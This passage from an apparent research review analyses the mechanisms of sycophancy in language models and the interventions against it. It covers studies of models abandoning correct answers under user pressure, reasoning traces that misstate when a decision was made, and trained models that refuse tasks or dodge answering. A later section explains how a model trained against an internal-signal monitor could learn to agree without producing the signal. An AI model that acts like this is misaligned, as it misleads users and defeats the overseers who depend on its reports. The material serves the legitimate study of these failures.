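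The jury names an answer, so it resembles a user who states an opinion more than one who asks "Are you sure?" Yao and colleagues provide a clue about how models respond when an objection names a rival answer. Most of the chat-trained models they tested gave up firmly held answers nearly as often as loosely held ones. Firm answers should have survived more often if a pull of fixed strength had to overcome the model's support for Canberra, or if pressure removed only a fraction of that support. Redirected retrieval could explain the result, because the model would answer Sydney whenever Sydney received more than half of the retrieval heads' output, however strong that output was. But the researchers interpret the result as compliance with the user's disagreement, and they measured only answer probabilities, so it is still unknown whether the retrieval heads switch to the rival answer equally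 often on firm and loose questions.

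## Sycophancy in models that reason before answering

When a model writes out its reasoning before answering, a user's wrong opinion can affect the answer in two ways. It can directly influence the step that produces the answer, as in most of the experiments so far, which made the model answer immediately. It can also change the written reasoning, which becomes input to every later step. If a user says that the capital of Australia is Sydney, the model might begin, "Sydney is the country's largest city, so it would make sense as the capital." When the model answers, its attention heads can copy "Sydney" from its own reasoning as well as from the user's message.

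Both accounts describe a single pass through the layers, but a model runs one pass for every token it writes. If pressure suppresses "Canberra" in one pass, the resulting sentence can influence hundreds of later passes in which no suppression occurs. Tracing the final token might then show only that the model followed the conclusion it had already written. The influence of a model's own earlier text can be strong. In Kumarappan and Mujoo's experiment, Llama-3.1-8B gave in more often when the wrong arguments appeared as its own earlier replies than when they came from other models.

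Researchers could test whether a user's opinion changes the answer directly or through the written reasoning by swapping the reasoning between runs. They would take reasoning that the model wrote in response to a user's opinion and insert it after a prompt with no opinion, then do the reverse. The opinion acted through the reasoning if the answer follows the inserted reasoning, and directly if the answer follows the prompt.

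*Conserved Verdicts, Drifting Commitments* (2026) distinguishes two measures of where a model stands partway through its reasoning. The *commitment* is the probability of a right answer if the model has to answer immediately, and the *verdict* is the probability of a right answer if it reasons to the end. The difference matters because, in *How Post-Training Influences Verbalized Algorithmic Computation in Language Models* (2026), models could often answer arithmetic problems correctly before reasoning, but became less able to do so partway through and settled on the right answer only near the end. So if a model favors Canberra early and then stops favoring it, that doesn't show that it had settled on Canberra or that pressure suppressed the answer.

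### Sentences that commit a model to agreement

Duszenko looked for the sentences where reasoning turns towards the user's answer in four small reasoning models. Three had learned from the outputs of DeepSeek-R1, a much larger reasoning model. The fourth, Falcon-H1R-7B, combines transformer layers with layers of a different design, Mamba. Simply adding "I think it's X" to a school science question didn't reliably make the models agree, so the user spent several turns describing worries or personal troubles before asking the question and suggesting a wrong answer.

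To test a sentence, Duszenko cut the reasoning off just before it and just after it, and had the model finish 20 times from each point. The importance of sentence *k* is

Imp(*k*) = acc(before *k*) − acc(after *k*)

where acc is the share of completions that end in the right answer. A *sycophantic anchor* lowers accuracy by at least 50 percentage points, and a *correct anchor* raises it by at least 50.

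In one conversation, a user whose grandmother's village had been destroyed by a tsunami asked which geological events are most common at tectonic plate boundaries, and suggested tidal waves and sedimentation. For its first four sentences, the model leaned towards the right answer, earthquakes and volcanoes. In the fifth, it mentioned the destroyed village and leaned towards tidal waves, and the log ratio of the right answer's probability to the suggested answer's fell from 5.4 to −2.4. In the next sentence, the model conceded that earthquakes and volcanoes were "definitely related", which made the two answers about equally likely. The model clearly hadn't lost the right answer, though one selected example is weak evidence about other conversations.

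Duszenko then trained probes on the models' internal states at the end of each sentence. The table shows the probes' balanced accuracy in separating sycophantic anchors, correct anchors and neutral sentences. Guessing would give 50%.

| Model | Sycophantic or correct | Sycophantic or neutral | Correct or neutral | Asymmetry, in points |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| R1-Distill-Llama-8B | 84.6% | 77.5% | 64.0% | 13.5 |
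| Falcon-H1R-7B | 79.3% | 75.5% | 72.2% | 3.3 |
| R1-Distill-Qwen-7B | 76.1% | 73.2% | 70.1% | 3.1 |
| R1-Distill-Qwen-1.5B | 73.8% | 76.9% | 70.6% | 6.3 |

The asymmetry in the last column is how much sycophantic anchors stand out from neutral text compared with correct anchors. It is large only in the Llama model.

Duszenko also concludes that the prompt doesn't determine sycophancy, because probes on the prompt's last token scored only 55–68%, compared with 73–78% at the anchor. This is convincing for Llama, where the score rose from 55.1% to 72.9%. But in the smallest Qwen model it rose only from 68.3% to 76.8%, so about two thirds of the improvement over guessing was available before the model wrote anything. This suggests that both routes matter and that their relative importance differs between models.

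### An untested suppression hypothesis

Duszenko proposes that a model must actively suppress its knowledge of the right answer to agree with the user, and that this suppression leaves the extra trace that the probes detect. If so, the asymmetry should be greater when the model is more confident of the right answer, and the trace should be concentrated in the layers that select an answer.

Duszenko reports no test of either prediction. Testing the first would take little new work, because the study already ran each question ten times without pressure. The test would compare questions the model always got right with those it sometimes missed. Testing the second would require probes on more layers. The main search covered only about the last quarter of each model, while retrieval in Llama-3.1-8B, on which the study's Llama model is based, starts about halfway through. Even if the second prediction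 were confirmed, it wouldn't distinguish suppression from redirected retrieval, which would also affect those layers.

A simpler explanation for the asymmetry is that the probe may detect only which answer the reasoning was heading for. Conversations in which the model kept the right answer outnumbered the others by 408 to 101, so most neutral sentences probably come from reasoning that was heading for the right answer. Most correct anchors do too, but sycophantic anchors come from reasoning that was heading for the user's answer. Such a probe would therefore separate sycophantic anchors from neutral sentences more easily than it would separate correct ones.

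Other differences could also help the probe. In the Llama model, Duszenko found that sycophantic anchors contain the word "user" ten times as often as correct anchors and tend to come earlier in the reasoning. The probe also had more sycophantic anchors to learn from (1,462, compared with 360 correct ones). A classifier using only word frequencies did about as well as the probes in both Qwen models, and better in Falcon (75.9% compared with 67.2%, using a lower threshold for anchors). In Llama, the probe beat this classifier by 15 points, so that model's state contains information beyond word choice. That information could be the sentence's position or the answer the model was about to give. Comparing sycophantic anchors with neutral sentences at similar positions in the same reasoning would remove most of these differences.

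Duszenko reports a second asymmetry in Llama: at least one strong anchor appeared in 87% of the sycophantic cases but only 13% of the correct ones. This follows largely from the definition of importance. The importance of all the sentences in a piece of reasoning adds up to the accuracy at the start minus the accuracy at the end. Suppose that accuracy starts at 80%, roughly the share of conversations that ended correctly. If the reasoning ends in the user's answer, accuracy must fall by 80 points, and one sentence may account for most of the fall. If it ends correctly, accuracy rises by only 20 points overall, so no sentence can add 50 points unless an earlier one has taken some away. Sycophantic cases probably started below 80%, but the imbalance would remain.

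The same calculation casts doubt on the anchor labels. The 1,462 sycophantic anchors come from about 88 pieces of reasoning, or about 17 in each, but the average piece is only about 20 sentences long. Seventeen falls of at least 50 points total at least 850 points. Accuracy can drop by no more than 100 points overall, so at least eight other sentences must have raised it sharply, and it must have swung up and down almost throughout. Sycophantic reasoning may be longer than average, but the labels may also mark sentences that don't change the outcome, such as those written when accuracy was already low.

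These results are therefore compatible with active suppression but hardly favour it over the other accounts. The log ratio in the tsunami example doesn't distinguish them either, because it doesn't show which answer's probability changed. Duszenko recorded the probabilities of all four options at every sentence, so the data could show whether the right answer also became less likely relative to the two options nobody had mentioned.

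### How far reasoning protects the right answer

*Good Arguments Against the People Pleasers* (Feng, Chen and colleagues, 2026) compared direct answers with answers given after step-by-step reasoning. Six models were given about 3,000 multiple-choice questions with right answers, covering general knowledge, common misconceptions and mathematics. They were also given about 3,000 questions without right answers, such as moral dilemmas. Either the user suggested an option, or the prompt said that a Stanford professor thought an option was "possibly true". The table shows how often the models switched to a wrong suggestion on questions they had first answered correctly.

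| Model | User, direct | User, with reasoning | Professor, direct | Professor, with reasoning |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-7B | 38.3% | 8.2% | 83.9% | 20.7% |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 50.5% | 25.1% | 50.7% | 18.4% |
| Gemma-2-9B | 21.9% | 14.5% | 50.4% | 23.3% |
| GPT-3.5 | 32.1% | 23.9% | 77.3% | 44.2% |
| o3-mini | 5.5% | 1.3% | 21.8% | 11.6% |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 8.1% | 17.2% | 16.0% | 25.1% |

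Reasoning reduced agreement with the user in five of the six models, often by more than half, but increased it in Claude 3.5 Sonnet. Across all questions with right answers, reasoning removed Claude's agreement in 49 cases and introduced it in 159. In Qwen, it removed agreement in 332 cases and introduced it in 26.

A model that agrees with the user less often may still abandon its original answer. When a user suggested an answer, Llama switched to a third option, neither its original answer nor the user's, in 31% of cases with reasoning and 4% without. Feng and colleagues count these switches as independent reasoning. But they took the original answer from a direct prompt, so some of the switches might have happened without any suggestion.

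Reasoning also protected less reliably against a user's doubt. On 100 questions with right answers, the user replied to the model's answer, "I don't think that's right. Are you sure?" Claude's accuracy fell from 88% to 60% when it reasoned, but only from 81% to 75% when it answered directly. Qwen's accuracy rose slightly with reasoning, from 72% to 74%, and fell without it, from 62% to 54%.

These figures don't support one account over another. Working through a question could strengthen the model's support for the right answer or its inhibition of agreement with the user. It could also put the right answer into the text, where retrieval heads can attend to it.

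Comparisons between kinds of model show less benefit from reasoning than comparisons within one model. In *Agentic Scaffolding Amplifies Sycophantic Behavior in Large Language Models*, reasoning models gave in 17.3% of the time and other models 21.5%, a difference that could be due to chance. According to *The Yes-Bias in LLM Reasoning*, a newer model, GPT 5.2 at a high reasoning setting, behaved sycophantically on 36% of maths problems that contained a contradiction. However, accepting a flawed problem is a looser kind of sycophancy than giving up a known answer.

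### What the written reasoning leaves out

Feng and colleagues also split the reasoning of three open models into ten equal parts and made the model answer after each. They measured the margin between the original and suggested answers with a *tuned lens*, which is a logit lens with a trained correction for each layer. The margin moved from favoring the user's answer to favoring the model's own when reasoning corrected the model's agreement, and the other way when reasoning caused it. They conclude that sycophancy develops during reasoning and isn't fixed by the prompt.

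Most of this pattern necessarily follows from how they grouped the cases. In a corrected case, the model agreed when it answered directly but not after reasoning, so the margin had to change sign at some point. It would be more informative to know whether the change was gradual or abrupt, but averaging obscures this. Scalena, Candussio and colleagues (2026) found in *Beyond the Commitment Boundary* that reasoning models often move from passing guesses to a stable answer in a single step. If each case switched abruptly at a different point, the average would still look gradual.

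The models already leaned towards the suggested answer before they wrote anything, and the instruction to reason step by step also weakened that lean on its own.

Analysis with sparse autoencoders showed a similar pattern. For each model, Feng and colleagues chose features by searching a public database for the word "sycophantic", then tracked them in 50 corrected cases and 50 in which the model ended up agreeing. In the corrected cases, the features were active early, dropped sharply within the first half of the reasoning and stayed low. In the others, they faded less or grew stronger. Feng and colleagues describe the fading as suppression of sycophantic features, which is the opposite of suppressing the right answer. The fading is consistent with the model inhibiting its tendency to agree, or with that tendency weakening by itself.

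Even that reading is tentative, and the researchers call the analysis only illustrative. Some of the selected features have labels such as "fans", "Democratic" and "presidential", which have little to do with sycophancy. The features might also fade because the text moves on from the user's remark to the question. Tracking them while the model reasons about the same questions without a suggestion would test this.

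The correction is rarely visible in the reasoning. In most corrected cases, the reasoning neither mentioned the suggestion nor discussed the suggested option at unusual length. The reasoning could also mislead a reader about when the model decided. *When Reasoning Traces Become Performative* (2026) reports that nine open models often kept reasoning in the text after they had internally settled on an answer. For this reason, *Talked Out of the Truth* (2026) scores sycophancy in the reasoning separately from sycophancy in the answer, and doesn't count reasoning as sycophantic if it considers the user's belief and rejects it.

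When models ended up agreeing with the user on questions with right answers, the most common fault was inconsistency, where the reasoning supported another answer or none but the model still chose the user's option. In a published example of a related fault, a calculation error, Qwen got 2 on a maths problem, which wasn't among the options, so it gave the user's answer, 12.5. Suppression isn't needed to explain this, because the model had no usable answer of its own and the user had supplied one.

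Cases in which the reasoning supports the right answer are more revealing. If a model reasons its way to Canberra but then answers Sydney, that reasoning can't have produced the answer, so the user's opinion probably affected the final step directly. Patching that step could show whether pressure from the user lowered Canberra's score or only raised Sydney's.

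## How each account changes the choice of intervention

Where developers should intervene to keep a model answering "Canberra" under pressure depends on which account is correct. If inhibition has failed, they should strengthen the error signal or increase its influence over the answer. If pressure activates suppressors, they should remove them. If the user's opinion redirects retrieval, they should keep that opinion from reaching the retrieval heads or remove it from the prompt. If the model has no signal that the user is wrong, they need to teach it the missing facts or to check the user's claim against facts it already stores.

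A successful fix is weak evidence for the account that recommended it, because most fixes work under more than one account.

### The same fix under different causes

The table uses the earlier toy model to show how much each fix would achieve. It gives *D*, Canberra's lead over Sydney in logits, when the support *a* is 4 and the pull of agreement *g* is 5. The column headings give the values of the brake *k*, the suppression *s* and the redirected share *r*.

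| Fix | Brake fails (*k* = 0.1) | Support suppressed (*s* = 0.6, *k* = 0.6) | Retrieval redirected (*r* = 0.6) |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | −0.5 | −0.4 | −0.8 |
| Set the brake to 0.6 | 2 | −0.4 | −0.8 |
| Set the brake to 0.8 | 3 | 0.6 | −0.8 |
| Remove the suppression | −0.5 | 2 | −0.8 |
| Raise the support *a* to 6 | 1.5 | 0.4 | −1.2 |
| Remove the opinion | 4 | 4 | 4 |

If the brake has failed, restoring it to 0.6 brings Canberra's lead, *D*, to 2, and there is no suppression to remove. If pressure has instead suppressed Canberra's support, the brake is already at 0.6. Raising it to 0.8 restores the right answer with a lead of only 0.6, while removing the suppression gives a lead of 2.

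The difference would show up with a more insistent user. If the pull rises from 5 to 9, the model with the stronger brake agrees with the user again (*D* = −0.2), but the model without the suppression still answers Canberra (*D* = 0.4). Testing a fix under stronger pressure than it was built for therefore gives some evidence about the cause.

Failed fixes can be more informative than successful ones. Strengthening the model's support for Canberra helps if the model is failing to inhibit agreement, or if pressure suppresses a fraction of that support. If pressure redirects retrieval, the same fix makes the model more likely to answer Sydney, because most of the stronger output goes there. Yao and colleagues found that chat models give up firmly held answers nearly as often as loosely held ones. This fits redirected retrieval and suggests that further training on facts a model already knows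 would do little to protect those answers.

Facts the model doesn't know are a different problem. *Simple synthetic data reduces sycophancy in large language models* (2023) trained models on artificial examples to stop them from following users' opinions. The training worked best when the examples excluded claims whose truth the model didn't know, probably because a model that can't tell true claims from false ones can only learn a general rule about how often to agree.

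### Taking the opinion out of the prompt

Removing the user's opinion from the prompt works under every account in the toy model, so its success doesn't help identify the cause. It is also the only fix in the table that needs no access to the model's weights. Dubois, Ududec and colleagues (2026) tested a version of it on GPT-4o, GPT-5 and Claude Sonnet 4.5 in *Ask Don't Tell*.

One experiment used 40 yes/no questions on debatable subjects, such as whether couples with the same mother tongue have stronger bonds, and ten statements with the same content as each question, from plain assertions to "I am convinced that...". Two AI judges scored the replies from 0 to 15 for excessive agreement, flattery and similar faults. Questions produced almost no sycophancy, while statements scored 24 percentage points higher. Replies were more sycophantic the more certain the user sounded.

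The researchers then had a model turn each statement into a question before answering it. The table shows estimated sycophancy on the study's statistical scale, where lower is better.

| Treatment of the user's statement | Estimated level |
|---|---|
| None | 1.13 |
| Instruction to answer without being sycophantic | 0.51 |
| The same model rewrites it as a question, then answers | 0.16 |
| A separate model rewrites it, and the answering model receives only the question | −0.55 |

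Rewriting the user's statement worked better than telling the model not to be sycophantic, and it worked best when the answering model never received the original. When one model both rewrites and answers, the user's opinion stays in the text, where attention heads can still use it. This could explain the difference, although a separate model might also follow the rewriting instruction more reliably.

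Changing "I believe" to "the user believes" had a much smaller effect, and it reduced sycophancy less than the plain instruction did. Wang and colleagues had found a larger benefit from third-person wording, but they attributed the opinion to someone other than the user.

None of these questions had a right answer, so the study can't show whether rewriting restores a correct answer that the model gave up under pressure. A rewritten factual question would also still name the wrong answer. For example, "Is Sydney the capital of Australia?" leaves out the user's opinion but still mentions Sydney. Rewriting would help less if the model's mistake comes from copying a name rather than deferring to an opinion.

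Rewriting the user's message as a bare question could also discard useful information. If a user says "I think it's Sydney, because the government has just moved there", the rewrite removes the reason along with the opinion. Among other prompt-level defences, the strongest that Kumarappan and Mujoo tried failed against combinations of pressure it wasn't designed for, whereas adding one dissenting model helped in every framing they tested.

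### Changing selected attention heads

*Pinpoint tuning*, an earlier approach, retrains only the attention heads that seem responsible for sycophancy. *From Yes-Men to Truth-Tellers* (2024) found these heads by path patching from each head to the output, keeping the other heads fixed.

Because the method keeps the other heads fixed, it counts only effects that reach the output directly or through MLP layers. A head that works by changing what a later head attends to would seem unimportant. The opinion heads that Chen and colleagues later described probably work this way, since they act before retrieval begins. Pinpoint tuning might therefore miss them and retrain the retrieval heads instead. That could still reduce sycophancy, but it would alter components the model needs for ordinary questions.

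If retraining the right heads helped, that wouldn't show whether the cause was failed inhibition or redirected retrieval. Both accounts predict this improvement, because training can strengthen a head that holds agreement back as easily as it can weaken one that promotes it.

CAUSM, a method from 2025, reweights certain heads to reduce the influence of spurious cues about the user's preferences. This is closer to the intervention needed if retrieval is redirected, because turning down a head that carries the user's opinion would block the opinion before retrieval. Chen and colleagues showed that silencing even one opinion head can greatly raise Llama-3.1-8B's accuracy under pressure.

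Those gains come from questions where the user was wrong. If the same heads also carry correct suggestions, silencing them would make it harder for users to correct the model's mistakes.

### Resisting pressure and accepting evidence

*Sycophancy Suppression Can Impair Rational Updating* (Ma, Zou and colleagues, 2026) measured this side effect in four open models of 3 to 8 billion parameters. When a model answered correctly, the user named a wrong answer and asked, "Are you sure?" When it answered incorrectly, it received a reference note that supported the right answer. The note was either worded neutrally or presented as the user's own claim, beginning "I think".

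*Unsupported yielding* means abandoning a right answer under pressure, and *rational updating* means correcting a wrong answer after reading evidence. Before any intervention, Llama-3.1-8B yielded in 70.5% of cases on average and updated in 60.7%. When the user presented the same evidence as their own claim, it updated in 53.9%.

The researchers then used direct preference optimisation to train the models to keep correct answers under pressure. The table shows the resulting changes for Llama-3.1-8B, in percentage points.

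| Questions | Yielding | Updating, neutral note | Updating, user's claim |
|---|---|---|---|
| TruthfulQA (misconceptions) | −26.6 | +0.1 | −3.0 |
| PopQA (obscure facts) | −41.9 | +9.6 | +11.3 |
| EX-FEVER (true or false) | −32.9 | −53.7 | −48.9 |
| AQuA (maths problems) | −25.9 | −18.3 | −53.2 |

Across the four models and four question sets, the training reduced yielding in 12 of 16 cases, but in 9 of those 12 it made updating worse on at least one measure. This count treats small losses, such as the 3 points on TruthfulQA, the same as losses of 50 points. Training models to follow evidence improved updating in 13 cases, but in 7 of those it also increased yielding.

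The largest loss, on EX-FEVER, may be a poor measure of how models use evidence. Its questions have only two possible answers, so a model that starts with the wrong one becomes right by switching, whether or not it uses the note. Before the training, Llama switched readily on EX-FEVER, yielding in 91.2% of cases and updating in 79.9%. Training that made it less likely to switch, whatever the reason, would lower both figures. Ma and colleagues could test this by giving the model an irrelevant note.

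That explanation works less well for AQuA, which has five options. There, the model's updating fell far more when the evidence began with "I think", as the pressure message did. The training may have taught the model to resist messages with that opening.

The toy model shows how a stronger brake could cause such losses. Suppose the model wrongly favours Sydney by 1 point, and a user with good evidence pulls it towards Canberra with a strength of 5. A brake of 0.6 leaves a pull of 2, so the model corrects itself. A brake of 0.9 leaves only 0.5, and the model keeps its mistake. An error signal based on the model's own beliefs wouldn't prevent this, because it would mark the user's correct claim as wrong. To be selective, the brake also has to respond to the quality of the evidence.

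Training on both goals together produced better results. In Llama-3.1-8B, it reduced yielding and improved both measures of updating on three of the four question sets. Across all models, it reduced yielding and improved at least one measure of updating in 10 of 16 cases, so the trade-off is common but not inevitable. Qwen3-8B, which rarely yielded to begin with, was the hardest to improve. Training it to resist pressure made it yield more often on all four sets.

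### Shared heads and neurons

Ma and colleagues looked for the source of the trade-off inside the models. They estimated how much each MLP neuron and attention head contributed to yielding and to updating, then compared the 50 neurons and 50 heads that ranked highest for each behavior. On TruthfulQA, 32 to 45 of the neurons and 26 to 35 of the heads were the same for both, depending on the model. Across all question sets, 38–90% of the top 50 neurons matched, compared with less than 0.03% expected by chance.

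They also found that the average changes in the residual stream after pressure and after evidence pointed in similar directions, with cosine similarities between 0.40 and 0.84. If a model uses the same components to accept a bare claim and to accept evidence, an intervention on those components should affect both. The same should hold under redirected retrieval, because heads that fetch an answer from the conversation could fetch it from a user's remark or from a reference note.

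The method probably exaggerates the overlap, though. For both behaviours, the baseline was a conversation with no second message, so the results include everything the model does merely because another message has arrived. Components that produce the final answer would also rank highly in both lists, and in three of the four models the highest-ranked neurons were most common in the last layer. Using a neutral second message as the baseline would remove the part of the overlap unrelated to pressure or evidence.

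The components affect the answer. Copying the activations of the top 5,000 components from a run with pressure or evidence into a run without it reproduced 63–85% of the change in the margin between the right and wrong answers. But the study tested the two lists separately and didn't remove only the shared components to see whether yielding and updating both decreased.

They then tried to separate yielding from updating by steering. They subtracted from each direction the part that lay along the other. This *orthogonalisation* should let them reduce yielding without affecting updating. They counted a steering setting as selective if it didn't increase yielding and improved both measures of updating. The number of selective settings rose from 5 to 10 out of 36 with orthogonalisation.

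Even this modest gain is uncertain, because the test set had only 120 questions and some of the 36 settings would look selective by chance. In the best setting for Llama-3.2-3B, yielding fell by 4.4 points and each measure of updating rose by 1.3. Judging from the percentages, this was a net change of two questions for yielding and one for each measure of updating. Qwen3-8B's only selective setting left yielding unchanged and improved each measure of updating by one question.

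The clearest improvement came from steering attention heads in Gemma-3-4B with the original directions, before orthogonalisation. This reduced yielding by 10.3 points and raised updating by 6.2 and 9.9 points.

### Less agreement without more correct answers

A model that stops agreeing with the user hasn't necessarily returned to the right answer. This distinction is especially important for *inoculation prompting*, in which developers train the model on prompts that openly request an unwanted behaviour. The model should learn to associate the behaviour with the request, and so be less likely to show it when the request is absent.

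*Inoculation Prompting* (2025) applied the method to Gemma 2B with greatest common divisor problems. In the training data, the user always proposed a correct solution, which taught the model to agree. Telling the model in the training prompts that the user was right usually made it agree less with wrong solutions later. Telling it to praise the user reduced its later praise but not its agreement with wrong solutions.

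*Why Inoculation Prompting Fails on Sycophancy* redesigned the task to stop models from relying on shortcuts and recorded what the models did when they didn't agree with the user. It tested 16 inoculation prompts in two positions, with four training runs for each. Placing the prompt after the user's message worked best, reducing agreement by 20.9 points on average and by up to 55.3. But the models gave a genuine correction in less than 0.6% of replies in every condition.

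Instead, they refused the task, gave no usable answer, avoided committing to an answer, or seemed to disagree while keeping the user's false answer or reasoning. The study calls this *behavioural substitution*, and found it whenever agreement fell by at least 10 points.

In terms of the toy model, the training made "Sydney" less likely but did not make "Canberra" the most likely answer. If failed inhibition were the whole problem, restoring inhibition should have been enough, because the support for the right answer would still be there. This assumes the models could solve the problems without a user's suggestion. If they couldn't, they had no right answer to recover and would first need to get better at arithmetic.

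The training data may be a simpler explanation. The original study used examples in which the user is always right, and such examples never show a model how to correct anyone. Pandey's preference training did include corrections, and it also reduced agreement.

The fall in agreement may be partly misleading. *Conditionalization Confounds Inoculation Prompting Results* (Riché and Warncke, 2026) examined seven setups and found that researchers can misread such results if they don't control for differences between training and test prompts. Inoculation creates such a difference because the added instruction is missing at test time. A model may show less of any trained behaviour simply because the test prompt looks less like the prompts it was trained on.

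The unwanted behaviour can also return. *Hidden-State Similarity Predicts Re-Elicitation After Inoculation Prompting* (2026) studied two behaviours in Qwen2.5 models. Prompts were more likely to bring a behaviour back if they put the model in an internal state similar to its state during the inoculated training. The evidence is correlational, but it suggests that inoculation prompting makes a behaviour less likely by default without removing the model's ability to produce it.

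Agreement rates alone can't detect these problems. A fair test of any intervention would separately count replies that give the right answer, the user's answer, another answer, or no answer. Those counts would also help distinguish the two accounts, because removing a suppressor should increase right answers in particular, while weakening the tendency to agree could increase any kind of reply other than the user's answer.

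### Three kinds of agreement in one model

The best intervention may also depend on the kind of agreement. Jain, Yost and Abdullah (2026) divided sycophancy into three modes in *Gotta Catch them all*: agreeing to keep a relationship warm, to win approval, or to avoid conflict. They wrote 948 situations involving social pressure and had Gemma-2-9B respond to each one in a persona designed to produce one of the modes, or in a neutral persona. The modes' names describe the personas and don't imply that the model feels warmth or fear.

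An AI judge had difficulty telling the resulting replies apart, and picked the correct persona out of five in 57.8% of cases. Probes on the model's internal states separated the modes perfectly from layer 14 onwards, but they may have detected the persona descriptions in the prompt. Without personas, probes still reached 96.7% at layer 18. However, the situations used to produce each mode differed in wording, which the probes could also have detected.

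The researchers then silenced 96 attention heads, one at a time. Silencing any of 26 heads disrupted the warm mode more than approval-seeking or conflict avoidance, and no head was specific to either of those two. The researchers suggest that developers could reduce the warm mode by targeting particular heads, but would need broader changes to the model's internal states to reduce the other two.

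They haven't tested this advice, and some of their results count against it. Silencing all the most important warm-mode heads together caused less than 5% as much disruption as removing the whole layer's output. So even for this mode, removing the heads they identified has little effect. They also searched only 6 of the model's 42 layers, so heads specific to the other modes could be in the layers they didn't search.

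Broader changes present a similar difficulty. Adding a few directions associated with approval-seeking to the neutral persona's internal states reproduced 98% of the change in behaviour. The figures were 86% for the warm mode and 40% for conflict avoidance. Yet removing the same directions when the model was already in the mode changed its output by less than 7%. The model doesn't depend on these directions to produce the behaviour, so subtracting them might do little to reduce any of the three modes.

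The situations mostly concern tact and loyalty, such as whether to criticise a colleague's plan, so the results may not apply to a question about Australia's capital.

### Overcorrection and tone

Reducing agreement too far makes a model resist users who are right. *SWAY* (2026) tested a prompt telling models to reason counterfactually before answering. It brought most models' sycophancy scores close to zero, including some that a direct instruction had failed to improve or had made worse. But Claude Haiku already leaned slightly against the user's position, with a score of −0.081, and the reasoning prompt lowered its score to −0.374. In the toy model, this is like raising the brake above 1, so that the user's opinion pushes the answer in the opposite direction.

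A model can also stop giving support that the user deserves. *FIGS* (2026) measured this in multi-turn conversations. A prompt for strict factual accuracy reduced sycophancy in all four models tested, but the models withheld warranted validation in 8.2–41.8% of cases. A more balanced prompt lowered Gemini 3.8 Flash's sycophancy rate from 64.4% to 24.9%, and GPT-6 Astra's from 27.4% to 8.2%, with almost no such failures.

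For Gemini, switching from the balanced prompt to the strict one cut sycophancy by another 17.5 points but raised the rate of withheld validation by 40.9 points. The researchers tuned the balanced prompt by hand on their own test, so its results show what is achievable on that test but not how well the prompt would work elsewhere.

Steering can have similar side effects. *Emotion Concepts and Their Function in a Large Language Model* (Sofroniew et al., 2026) identified directions in Claude Sonnet 4.5 that correspond to emotions. Suppressing directions such as "happy" and "loving" reduced sycophancy but made the model harsher. Similarly, Ibrahim, Hafner and Rocher (2026) found that training models to be warmer can make them less accurate and more sycophantic.

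Reducing a model's agreement with users doesn't have to make it harsher. Vennemeyer and colleagues found separate directions for agreement and praise, and steering along the agreement direction changed other behaviours very little. An intervention on a broad emotional direction probably changes tone and agreement together because the direction contributes to both. A narrower intervention is more likely to make the model answer "Canberra" without making it rude.

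### Using the error signal as a monitor

Developers who don't want to risk the side effects of altering a model could instead use its internal signals to detect sycophancy. A monitor could read the error signal while the model responds and flag any reply that agrees with a user's claim when the signal marks that claim as false. The system could then ask the question again without the user's opinion, or warn the user that the answer is unreliable.

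Monitoring a model's internal signal that the user is wrong would work only under some accounts. A monitor could read the signal if the model detects the error but other influences outweigh it. There would be nothing to read if the detector doesn't activate or the model lacks the relevant knowledge. If retrieval is redirected, the final position may never contain the right answer, though information about the user's error could exist elsewhere in the model. Pandey's probe could still read the error signal after preference training had reduced agreement, so a monitor might still work after a later attempt to fix the behaviour.

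A monitor for sycophantic replies would need to be much more accurate than current probes. Suppose 50 of every 1,000 replies are sycophantic, and a monitor catches 80% of them but wrongly flags 20% of the other 950. Its balanced accuracy would be 80%, about the same as that of the probes Duszenko trained to recognise sentences that turn reasoning towards the user's answer. The monitor would correctly flag 40 replies and wrongly flag 190, so only about one alarm in six would be correct. Checking whether each flagged reply accepts the user's claim would remove many false alarms.

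A monitor based on the model's beliefs also repeats the model's mistakes. If the model believes that Sydney is the capital of Australia, the signal will mark a user's correction to Canberra as false, and the system may warn against it. Content-free pushback such as "Are you sure?" contains no claim to mark as false, so the monitor would have to evaluate the model's original answer instead.

Developers would also have to be careful about training against the monitor. If they rewarded a model for not triggering it, the model could learn to agree with users without producing the signal. The signal survived Pandey's training, but that training rewarded the model for its replies, not for the probe's reading, so the result doesn't show that the signal would survive training against the monitor.

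A simpler check, which needs no internal signal, is to ask the same question with and without the user's opinion and compare the answers. This requires an extra run, and the system still has to determine whether the user gave a good reason for any change. But it detects when the model abandons its original answer, whether the cause was failed inhibition, suppression or redirected retrieval.
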